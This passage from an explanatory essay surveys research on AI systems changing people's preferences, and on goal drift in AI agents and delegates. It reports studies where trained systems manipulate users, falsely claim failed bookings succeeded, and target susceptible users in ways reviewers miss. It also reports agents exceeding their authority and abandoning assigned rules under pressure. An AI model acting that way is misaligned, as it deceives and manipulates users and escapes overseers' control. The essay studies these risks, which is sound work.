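With two programmes, a system can satisfy at most the larger bloc in any one month. That is 60 members in a 60–40 split, 80 in an 80–20 split and 100 if everyone agrees.

The same holds for disagreements of degree. Suppose the members share a hall, and each loses the square of the difference between the actual temperature and their ideal. If half want 18 degrees and half want 22, the best setting is 20 and everyone loses 4. If their ideals move to 19 and 21, everyone loses 1. The average loss at the best setting is the variance of the members' ideals, which measures only how spread out they are. A system can therefore raise its score by drawing everyone towards 16 degrees as easily as towards 20.

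Taking turns does not remove the incentive, because a rule that divides wins fairly at every split can still score higher when the split becomes more lopsided. Under Nash welfare, the best schedule for the 60–40 split has six A's and four B's, and members' geometric mean satisfaction (the 100th root of the product) is about 5.1 months. With an 80–20 split, the best schedule has eight A's and two B's, and the mean rises to about 6.1. With full agreement, it is 10.

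A system can also increase its reward by influencing people to give higher scores. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person originally gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to a push, but after being influenced gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to a push. The person prefers to be left alone in both states. But a system maximizing real-time reward over three steps still pushes them, because two pushes followed by inaction total 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for leaving them alone throughout.

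Systems that choose separately for each user don't have to settle disagreements between users, but some users are still easier to satisfy than others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note that there may be more content for some tastes, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than those with mild ones. Users whose choices are predictable are also easier to serve.

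### Capacity, incentive and lasting change

An AI system can be persuasive without having any reason to persuade, and a system that would gain from changing people may be bad at it. The evidence bears on three separate claims:

- **Capacity to persuade** means that a system can change what people say or do when someone directs it to. To test this, researchers could randomly assign members to talk to a chatbot that argues for A, then ask all members which programme they prefer.
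- **Incentive to persuade** means that the system's objective scores higher if people change. Researchers can calculate this for a simple model or train a system and see what it learns.
- **Observed lasting change** means that real people's preferences differ from the no-action baseline and still do so some time later.

A change in behaviour is not enough to show that preferences have changed, because members may attend A only because they have no alternative. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that behaviour and preference cause each other, and that people often adopt a behaviour before they come to like it. Members may therefore come to prefer A after months of attending it. Franklin and colleagues also distinguish preference change from manipulation, so even a lasting change does not show whether the system acted wrongly.

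### A simulated recommender

Carroll, Dragan and their co-authors tested the incentive in a simulation. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. At each step the recommender showed a selection of items, and the user picked one, usually something close to their taste. Users' tastes then drifted, under a rule adapted from economics, towards ones that would increase their reward from the content they expected to see. The researchers made users' choices more predictable in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from users who had moved there.

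One recommender optimised only the next step, while another used reinforcement learning to optimise long-term engagement. Each column in the table scores the items users chose by a different set of preferences. The scores are totalled over time and averaged across 1,000 simulated runs. The researchers approximated the no-action baseline with the tastes users would have developed if a recommender had picked items at random.

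| Recommender | Users' preferences at the time | Starting preferences | No-action preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, penalised for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by concentrating users' preferences in one region. Judged by users' starting preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The short-horizon system moved preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. With the random recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction, so a system that held them at 130 degrees would also have influenced users.

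The experiment shows that the incentive can exist and that ordinary training can produce a system that acts on it. It doesn't show that recommenders can shift real people's preferences this far, because Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated users to be that easy to influence. They also chose a setting in which influencing users would benefit the system, and they accept that not every real setting will be like this.

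The researchers hoped to make such shifts measurable before release. A model trained on records of past choices learned to predict how users would change under a new recommender. It overestimated the long-horizon system's combined score across the three columns, predicting 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. But it correctly ranked that system below the penalised one, for which it predicted 14.87 and the true figure was 16.05. The researchers could check these estimates only because they knew the simulated users' real tastes. With real users, they could compare the model's predictions with people's choices but not directly with their preferences.

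### Chatbots trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for similar incentives in chatbots. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The conversations covered four situations:

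| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | Apparent success | To claim that the booking worked, or discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
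| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy-style chats, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and gave them such encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

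Such targeting is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of missing them all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the model trained with 2% susceptible users and the original model. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of the trip.

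Training used conversations of only one or two exchanges, so these incentives, like those for clickbait, did not need a long horizon. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but they attribute this to unstable training. Their results are not evidence for or against the theorem about long horizons.

The experiment shows that the chatbot had an incentive to win approval and could do so with simulated users. It often didn't need to change their preferences, since the users in the therapy-style chats already wanted to do the harmful thing. The undecided users are the closest case to influence, because the chatbot's advice made them more likely to act, but this was only a change in simulated behaviour within a short conversation. The experiment is also two years old, and far more capable models have since replaced Llama-3-8B, so it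 can't show how often current chatbots behave this way.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly because it could have put people at risk. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which ordinary training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. This is evidence that models can change real people's judgements and that training can reward them for doing so, but misjudging one answer is different from a lasting change in what someone wants.

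### From persuasion to lasting change

More recent work raises concerns about personal assistants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but warns that a model that knows someone's values, biases and emotional weak points could choose the arguments most likely to move them. It argues that over a long relationship, a company's aims could gradually become the user's own preferences, a process it calls "preference laundering". *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that personalised assistants aim at whatever preferences they currently infer. An assistant that had changed its user's preferences would then aim at the new ones and appear to serve them well. Both papers identify ways influence could happen, but these arguments do not show how often it does.

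Whether a change in preference lasts may depend on the kind of preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. A chatbot might make someone want to attend A tonight without affecting what they value, and a survey straight after the conversation could mistake that new want for a change in values. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. The paper cites the finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when a survey gives its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. A study of influence therefore needs to ask everyone, including the no-action group, the same questions, and to ask them again months later.

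Comparing users with non-users also requires a lot of people. Suppose 70% of those who use a system end up preferring A, compared with 64% of those who don't. Researchers would need about 960 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 6-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the cooperative divided its 100 members into two groups of 50, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 9 or 10 points.

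Dividing a cooperative's members into users and non-users would not work well, because non-users still live with the programme the system picks for everybody and hear about the system from users. To isolate the effect of a shared system, researchers would have to compare whole cooperatives, some with the system and some without. They would need many cooperatives as well as many members, because people in the same cooperative tend to change their minds together.

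## Which preferences should count when people change

When a system causes 20 supporters of B to switch to A, someone must still decide whether to judge the system by the members' preferences in January or in December, even if its influence has been measured perfectly.

The same problem arises with one person. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, while complying would override the instruction she gave because she foresaw this situation. Now suppose the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up happy with habits that would have horrified her at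 the start.

### Parfit, Paul and Pettigrew

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered a man who wanted above all to be a poet when he was young. His desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. Now that he is older, the desire has gone. Parfit found it hard to believe that the old desire still gives the man a reason to write poems. If that is right, preferences stop counting once the person has dropped them.

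Alice is a counterexample. She made her request for a time when she would want something else, so wanting something else can't be enough to cancel it. Parfit's verdict would also help anyone who can change people's minds. If a system talks Alice out of her worries, it removes the preference that counted against doing so. The verdict is most convincing when a desire fades without outside pressure and the person never tried to bind their later self.

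In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers choices that change the chooser. Having a first child, for example, teaches people something they could not have learned any other way and changes what they care about. Prospective parents therefore can't know how good parenthood would be for them, and they would judge it by preferences they don't yet have. Paul argues that the usual method of comparing expected satisfaction fails here. She suggests that people decide partly by asking whether they want to discover who they would become.

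Critics reply that people can ask those who have already made the choice. If 80% of similar people are glad they had children, a prospective parent can use that figure as a forecast, which is a good answer to the lack of knowledge. But parenthood has already changed the people behind that figure, and people whom an AI system had turned into conspiracy theorists might also be glad they changed. Such testimony can predict how someone will feel after a change, but it doesn't settle how much their later approval should count.

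In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves like members of a group. He gives each self a weight and values each option by the weighted sum of their utilities, much as Harsanyi did for different people. Suppose the poet's younger self values a life of poetry 30 units more than a life without it, and his older self values it 20 units less. If the younger self has weight w and the older self 1 − w, poetry is better overall when 30w > 20(1 − w), or when w is above 40%.

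The result depends entirely on w, and on whether a unit means the same at 20 as at 60. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the deeper objection that weighing separate moments ignores the practical unity that makes them one person's life. The poet at 20 may save money for himself at 60 and make promises that he expects to keep. A system that can influence him also helps determine which older self will exist. Giving weight to future selves then rewards the system for creating selves that are easy to please.

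In a group, the weights must cover people as well as times. If each member's preferences counted once for every month of membership, a member of ten years would have 120 times the weight of someone who joined this month. Giving each member the same total weight would prevent this, but the group could still choose an option that no member now prefers. Suppose Ann and Ben used to prefer A strongly and now mildly prefer B, while Carol has always preferred B. If each of them combines their own past and present preferences before voting, Ann and Ben vote for A, and A wins by two votes to one even though all three now prefer B.

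### Eight possible objectives

For an AI system, the question is whose evaluation should determine each step's score. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, including the real-time reward that favoured converting the 20 members.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it permits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Adapting to any change | Rewards changes that raise later scores |
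| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Steps that the person comes to appreciate later | Ignores all earlier objections, so it rewards winning the person over |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Long projects that serve their original aims | Entrenches those aims, and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have been at each step had the system done nothing | Following changes that would have happened anyway | Gives no credit for improving on those changes, and can still favour influence |
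| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system leaves the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Help that changes nobody's preferences | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking only one step ahead | Immediate help | Allows quick tricks and rules out long plans |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, which the designer picks | Whatever that version would approve | Needs a justification for the designer's pick |
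| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | Influence that all of them find at least as good as inaction | Lets one version block a change that the others want |

The UD in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every possible version of the person finds the system's policy at least as good as inaction. The system then looks for a Pareto-efficient policy among the policies that meet this condition.

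A privileged reward could be based on the preferences someone would have with more knowledge and more time to think. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) is a well-known proposal of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see informed preferences as a partial solution. If members leave A because they have learned its true cost, the system can serve what they would have wanted if they had known earlier. This doesn't help when someone's old and new preferences are equally well informed. Carroll and colleagues add that nobody can enter an ideal state of mind to give feedback from it, and that ideal preferences can't in general be inferred from people's actual, biased feedback.

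They apply the objectives to Bob, whom a push turns into a conspiracy theorist, to the clickbait case and to two other people:

- **Derek**, whom they adapted from Parfit's poet, wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, but he hasn't started. His AI assistant could motivate him, and he would then dislike the life.
- **Diana** is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants it to nudge her every time.

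The next table gives the best policy under each objective for someone who starts with their original preferences. It leaves out privileged reward because the best policy under that objective depends on which version the designer picks.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Push | Leave alone | News until the last step, then clickbait | Push |
| Final reward | Push | Push until the last step | News | Push |
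| Initial reward | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Natural-shift reward | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

No objective in the table achieves all four results someone might want: leaving Bob alone, leaving Derek alone, avoiding clickbait and getting Diana off the sofa. Under initial reward, the system recommends clickbait because a trusting user rates it highly, and it keeps using that rating after the trust is gone. Under final reward, the system pushes Derek into poetry but stops at the last step. He then returns to his old ambition, so at the end he approves of his years as a poet.

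### Entrenching a preference or replacing it

A version of the cooking game *Overcooked* shows the central dilemma. A human and a robot make soup together. Each soup requires three onions and one plate, and earns 25 points. The human also gets θ points for delivering an onion and 1 − θ points for delivering a plate, where θ is between 0 and 1. Doing either job makes the human like that job more. At the start θ is 0, so the human cares only about plates, and the deliveries for one soup are worth 1 extra point. If θ were 1, they would be worth 3 extra points.

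Carroll and colleagues point out that a robot maximising real-time or final reward has an incentive to change the human's preferences, by blocking the plates until the human gives in and starts carrying onions. A robot maximising initial reward has an incentive to keep the original preferences in place by blocking the onions. Delivering a single onion would raise θ to 0.5, and the human might then spend more time on onions, which were worth nothing to them at the start. The robot would therefore prevent the human from trying onions even when trying them would raise the score.

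Reward lock-in means that a system unnaturally keeps a person's reward function in place. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences. If the system optimizes for those initial preferences, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, the system pushes him back, against his current wishes. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because if he still believes the theories, he will ask for more of them. A therapy chatbot that serves a client's initial preferences could likewise keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the client would otherwise have come to question.

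The cooperative has the same dilemma. Over a year, converting 20 members beats leaving everyone alone by real-time reward but not by the January preferences. Final reward, which uses the December preferences, also favours conversion. Each of the ten ordinary months of A would satisfy 80 members, for a total of at least 800, compared with 720 for leaving everyone alone. Judging by the January preferences protects members from conversion, but it would also keep A in place after 55 members had come to prefer B for their own reasons. It also counts people who have since left and leaves out everyone who has joined.

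Natural-shift reward would follow the members' own changes of mind and ignore those the system caused, even the ones members were glad of. To use it, the managers would have to estimate what preferences the members would have had each month without the system. Nobody observes these preferences, and the estimate would have to include newcomers who have never lived without the system.

### When the same numbers call for different answers

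Bob's case and Diana's have the same mathematical structure. The original self scores a push at −100 and inaction at 10, while the later self scores a push at 100 and inaction at −100. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. No formula that uses only these numbers can recommend both, so, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a general objective can't settle such cases from the scores alone. They don't claim that nudging Diana is certainly right, since she may have good reason to rest.

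The missing information could be how the change happens, whether it depends on false beliefs, or whether the person wanted to change. Franklin and colleagues suggest considering two more kinds of preference. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a wish to enjoy exercise or to be free of a racist instinct. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. Diana might be happy for evening reminders to make her keener on exercise, but object to a trainer that shamed her or influenced her without her noticing.

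Franklin and colleagues cite an argument that covert influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the preferences it gives them. By this standard, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not. The standard distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's if he doesn't want to become a believer and she does want to enjoy exercise.

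However, Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A vague wish to like running, for instance, would not justify waking Diana at five every morning. There is also no neutral way to identify someone's true preferences. Many theories favour those a person would form calmly and with full information, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments.

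Meta-preferences can change too. A system could persuade Bob that open-minded people explore forbidden ideas, then treat his new wish to explore them as permission to influence him further. Keeping his original answer on record would guard against this, but it would again entrench an initial preference.

Members of a group may also want the system to influence them in different ways. A chatbot can limit its reminders to people who asked for them, but a monthly programme affects everyone's tastes, including those of members who want the system to leave their preferences alone. The group therefore needs a shared rule about how much the system may influence them.

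### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose a numerical limit. They compare the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system's policy with those expected under a baseline policy:

gap at time t = distance between expected preferences under the system and under the baseline

The gap between preferences and the baseline must never exceed a step limit, and the sum of the gaps over all periods must not exceed a total budget. The step limit restricts the size of the gap at any one time, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change.

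Suppose Diana's enthusiasm for exercise would stay at 2 out of 10 all year without her AI trainer. Suppose also that the step limit is 3 points and the total budget is 12 points over 12 months.

| Effect on Diana | Largest gap | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point higher all year | 1 | 12 | Yes |
| 3 points higher for four months, then back to 2 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Rises by 1 point a month for three months, then stays 3 points higher | 3 | 33 | No |
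| 4 points higher for one month, then back to 2 | 4 | 4 | No |

A lasting change uses more of the budget every month, even after the system has stopped acting. Diana can be 3 points keener for four months only if she then loses all the extra enthusiasm. If she would naturally keep it, the trainer has to remove it to stay within the budget.

This is a serious problem for therapy, where lasting change is usually the aim. A client who kept a healthy new habit would use more of the budget than one who relapsed. A better version might count only changes in the gap against the budget. A gap that rose by 3 points and stayed there would then use 3 points of the budget, while one that rose by 3 and fell back would use 6. But reversing a harmful change would also use up budget, so a system that had harmed someone would have a reason to leave the harm in place.

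For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. An AI tutor would then use none of its budget if it changed a pupil's interests exactly as the human would have. But a better tutor would use some, while one as dogmatic as the human it replaced would use none. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is also unsuitable where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, because people may need help to change.

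The budget measures distance, so it can't distinguish Bob from Diana either. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other conditions. One forbids the system from increasing, on average, the factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences. This would stop it from feeding Bob false theories but still let it remind Diana to exercise. Another requires that people endorse what happened when they look back at the end. This condition uses their final preferences, so by itself it would reward the system for winning people over, but the budget limits how far the system can go to do so.

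With a group, the result depends on whether the budget applies to the average or to each member. In the shared hall, moving the members' ideals from 18 and 22 degrees to 19 and 21 leaves the average at 20, so a budget for the average would record no influence, even though every member's ideal moved by a degree. A budget for each member would detect this but would require a baseline for each as well. Members also influence one another, so a small push to a few of them could have a large effect on the rest.

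### Approval by every possible self

In formal terms, a policy passes ParetoUD's test of unambiguous desirability if

expected total reward under the policy ≥ expected total reward under inaction

for every reward function the person could come to have. Over three steps, inaction gives the original Bob 30, and each push would cost him 110. His original self therefore rules out every push, however much the later Bob would enjoy it.

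The same caution would stop the trainer from ever nudging Diana. It also becomes stricter as systems become more persuasive, because a system that can change people in more ways creates more possible selves with a veto. In the cooperative, every possible self of every member would have a veto. Almost any plan would then fail, leaving the members with whatever happens when the system does nothing, which may suit some of them much better than others. Carroll and colleagues say that if no action passes, people should ask whether to build the system at all.

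Approval by every self can also allow too much. In another of their examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three units and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this because each possible Charlie compares the amounts of water and takes his own level of anxiety as given, so none of them counts the harm of becoming more anxious. Yet Charlie's own score falls from −1 to −5 a day because he is more anxious.

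A group can also overlook changes to its members' preferences. Suppose the system could convert 20 supporters of B without changing any month's programme. If members score only the programmes, neither their old nor their new preferences give them a reason to object, and the conversion is allowed. To prevent this, members would need a way to object to the conversion itself. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about changes in preference, and suggest adding them.

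### Standards for a role

People often help friends, pupils and clients change without first working out which version of the person should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow the standards appropriate to their social roles, instead of taking anyone's preferences as the target. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which is open about its uncertainty and helps people make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It lets people's values grow through exploration and reflection, and avoids manipulating or restricting them.

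A good assistant might help Derek write a few poems, put him in touch with working poets and leave the decision to him. Considering the AI's role can also add what the scores left out for Bob and Diana. People use personal trainers partly for encouragement, so a polite nudge may be part of the job, but a news service's job doesn't include turning readers into conspiracy theorists.

To some extent, developers already use annotators' judgements as evidence about a standard, though they often describe these judgements as preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which may differ from whether they would personally enjoy it.

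When a system serves many people, all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree its standards. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. Adding up users' preferences would allow this, but an agreed standard might give copyright holders a veto. When judging harm, a group might give priority to the people most at risk. The cooperative's members could agree that the system may explain programme A but may not design a version of it to win converts, even if the converts would be grateful.

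Role standards leave some of the original problem unsolved. Two people may agree that an assistant must not manipulate anyone and still disagree about whether soothing Alice's worries counts as manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones. Stakeholders could still settle particular cases without a general theory, much as professions do with codes of conduct. But an agreement has less authority if some of the people it affects had no part in making it or no realistic way to refuse it, and future members can't take part at all.

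Standards drift as well. In the early 1960s, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, but by the late 1970s nearly all preferred to tell them. An AI system that still followed the older standard would hide diagnoses that patients now expect to hear. Standards may change more slowly than tastes because many people have to accept a new one, but a widely used system could influence them too. After years with flattering assistants, people might come to see flattery as part of good service, and annotators who shared that view would train the next assistant to flatter. A group would need to revise its standards when necessary, and to ask whether members want a revision because they have learned something or because the system has changed what they expect.

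## Drift in AI agents that act for stakeholders

After a group decides whose preferences count and how to aggregate them, someone still has to apply that rule every month. If the group gives this job to an AI agent, the agent's goals can drift until it no longer follows the rule, even if the rule is sound.

### Telling drift from other faults

Suppose the cooperative's agent picks B in June although 60 of the 100 members still prefer A. This counts as goal drift only if the agent followed the members' preferences in January and now follows something else under the same instructions. It may instead be following a new rule from the managers, or it may have miscounted, in which case it would probably pick A if it ran again. Its objective may also have been faulty from the start, if it always chose the option with more feedback forms, which happened to be A until June.

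The managers could give June's data to a fresh copy of the agent with January's instructions. If the fresh copy reliably picks A and the running agent reliably picks B, the cause must be something the running agent has accumulated since January.

Running a task several times helps to rule out chance as the cause of a violation. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents that use software tools stay within their authority, and ran each task four times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority in 57% of runs. If every run had carried the same 57% risk, about 97% of tasks would have produced at least one violation, but only 66% did. The violations were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. However, an agent that misread those tasks from the beginning would produce the same pattern, so to establish drift, a test must also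 show that the agent complied at first.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language-model agents in charge of a fund in a simulated stock market. In the system prompt (an agent's standing instructions), they gave each agent the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. No investment served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, each agent received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to switch.

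The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal at baseline − the same share under pressure

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly at baseline and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. Subtracting the baseline removes faults the agent would have shown without pressure. With a prompt that only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only" and told it to ignore the other goal nearly eliminated the drift.

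In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and return to low emissions once the fund reached a certain value. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when it had pursued profit for 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Most agents were better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones they already held. In the cooperative, an agent with the same weakness might apply a new rule to new decisions but leave old bookings in place.

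To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They also replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, and drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

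### Inherited drift and lost instructions

Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) found essentially no drift over 30 quarters in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A cooperative that gave its old agent's records to a better replacement model could therefore pass on the drift too.

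More explicit instructions helped some models. GPT-5 mini returned to the goal reliably only when the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held. A model's tendency to follow the system prompt over a contradictory user message poorly predicted its resistance to drift.

Menon and colleagues also tested models on a hospital queue, where most of them recovered after taking over from a drifting agent. The agents were instructed to put insured patients first and pressured to put the sickest first, so an agent that treated the sickest first counted as drifting. The score measures how closely an agent follows its instructions, not whether anyone should have given them. An agent that abandons a bad rule may do some good, but a group can't rely on an agent that abandons agreed rules whenever it is given an appealing argument.

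*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this problem in coding agents. The agents did 12 tasks in a row under a standing rule that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule put speed above security, GPT-5 mini's violations rose from none at the start to 100% by the ninth task. When the rule put security above speed, the model drifted little. Not all drift was towards caution. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes stopped anonymising user records when comments argued for more useful data. The projects were small and somewhat contrived, with ten runs per condition, but they show that an agent can follow a rule at first and later break it, even though the rule hasn't changed. They also suggest that anyone who can write in the files of a group's agent can manipulate it by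 appealing to values that its training made strong.

Agents can also lose instructions without any pressure. When a session grows too long, many agents replace its history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 instructions that users had given in 44 real sessions. The summaries kept 81% of them. They lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was building from the unfinished work, but that work may not show what it was told to avoid. The cooperative's agent would therefore be more likely to forget the rule against designing a version of A that wins converts than the instruction to pick the majority's programme. Managers could keep such rules outside the conversation and reinsert them each month.

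An agent's manner can change too. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift, a loss of the assistant's usual identity and tone, in long coding sessions. Of 23 models, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points on the judge's scale, and adding an anchor moved all 23 back towards their usual manner. A change of tone doesn't show that an agent is serving different preferences, so this is weaker evidence about goals than the investment and coding tests.

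### Conventions that no agent started with

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that put their own role above the group's task, such as a checker that keeps rejecting results that are good enough. A group can also acquire a bias that its members do not have when tested alone.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) showed this with a naming game. In each round, two randomly matched agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five games but did not know it belonged to a larger population. Groups of 24 nonetheless settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds of play for three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

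Some letters won far more often than expected by chance. An experiment with only two letters, Q and M, showed why. Llama-3.1-70B agents with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third game they picked it 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, then Q while its partner played M, went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Each new match then made M more likely in later games, until the whole group used it. Testing agents one at a time, before they had any history, would have missed the bias.

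The researchers next added agents that always used the rival letter. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. Among the AI agents, the threshold depended on both the model and the letter, ranging from 2% for one model (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for another. In one case, a group abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

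These agents represented no one and earned points only by matching, so the thresholds don't apply directly to delegates with opposing instructions. Their behavior still shows that agents can come to agree because of how they interact, and that what they agree on need not reflect any view they started with.

### When delegates talk to one another

Suppose each member of the cooperative has an AI delegate, and the delegates discuss the programmes before voting. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) report a closer test of this arrangement in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*. They gave ten agents firm views on subsidies for electric cars, five for and five against. A six-item questionnaire placed each agent between −1 and +1 after every round. Some groups discussed the issue for 20 rounds, while others only answered the questionnaire, providing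 a no-discussion baseline much like the no-action baseline for people.

| Model | Average movement without discussion | Average movement with discussion | Still on assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.11 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 60% |

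Every agent stayed on its assigned side without discussion, but with discussion, whether agents stayed depended heavily on the model, and the newest models were not the most likely to stay. The experiment used only three to five runs per condition and one model per group. Agents in the groups without discussion also wrote no statements, so part of the effect could come from writing statements rather than from reading those of others.

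An AI delegate that changes sides during a discussion may have heard a good argument that would also have persuaded the member it represents, but the member wasn't there to hear it. Researchers could show members the same discussion and compare how their positions change with how their delegates' did. Without such a check, the vote counts a change of mind that no member has had.

Mild views are harder to preserve. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave agents less committed views, the spread of opinion among Claude Opus 5 agents fell from 0.47 to 0.14 without any discussion, while among GPT-4.1 agents it rose to 0.60. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people value profiles from an international survey and had them converse. By its strictest measure, the values of only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters and 6.4% of Gemma-4-E4B's drifted, but many characters with moderate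 profiles ended up with more traditional, security-minded values than their profiles specified. The paper measured drift from each character's first two conversations, so it missed any distortion already present in them. A low drift rate is therefore not evidence that a delegate represented its person correctly at the start.

### How faithful delegates are to real people

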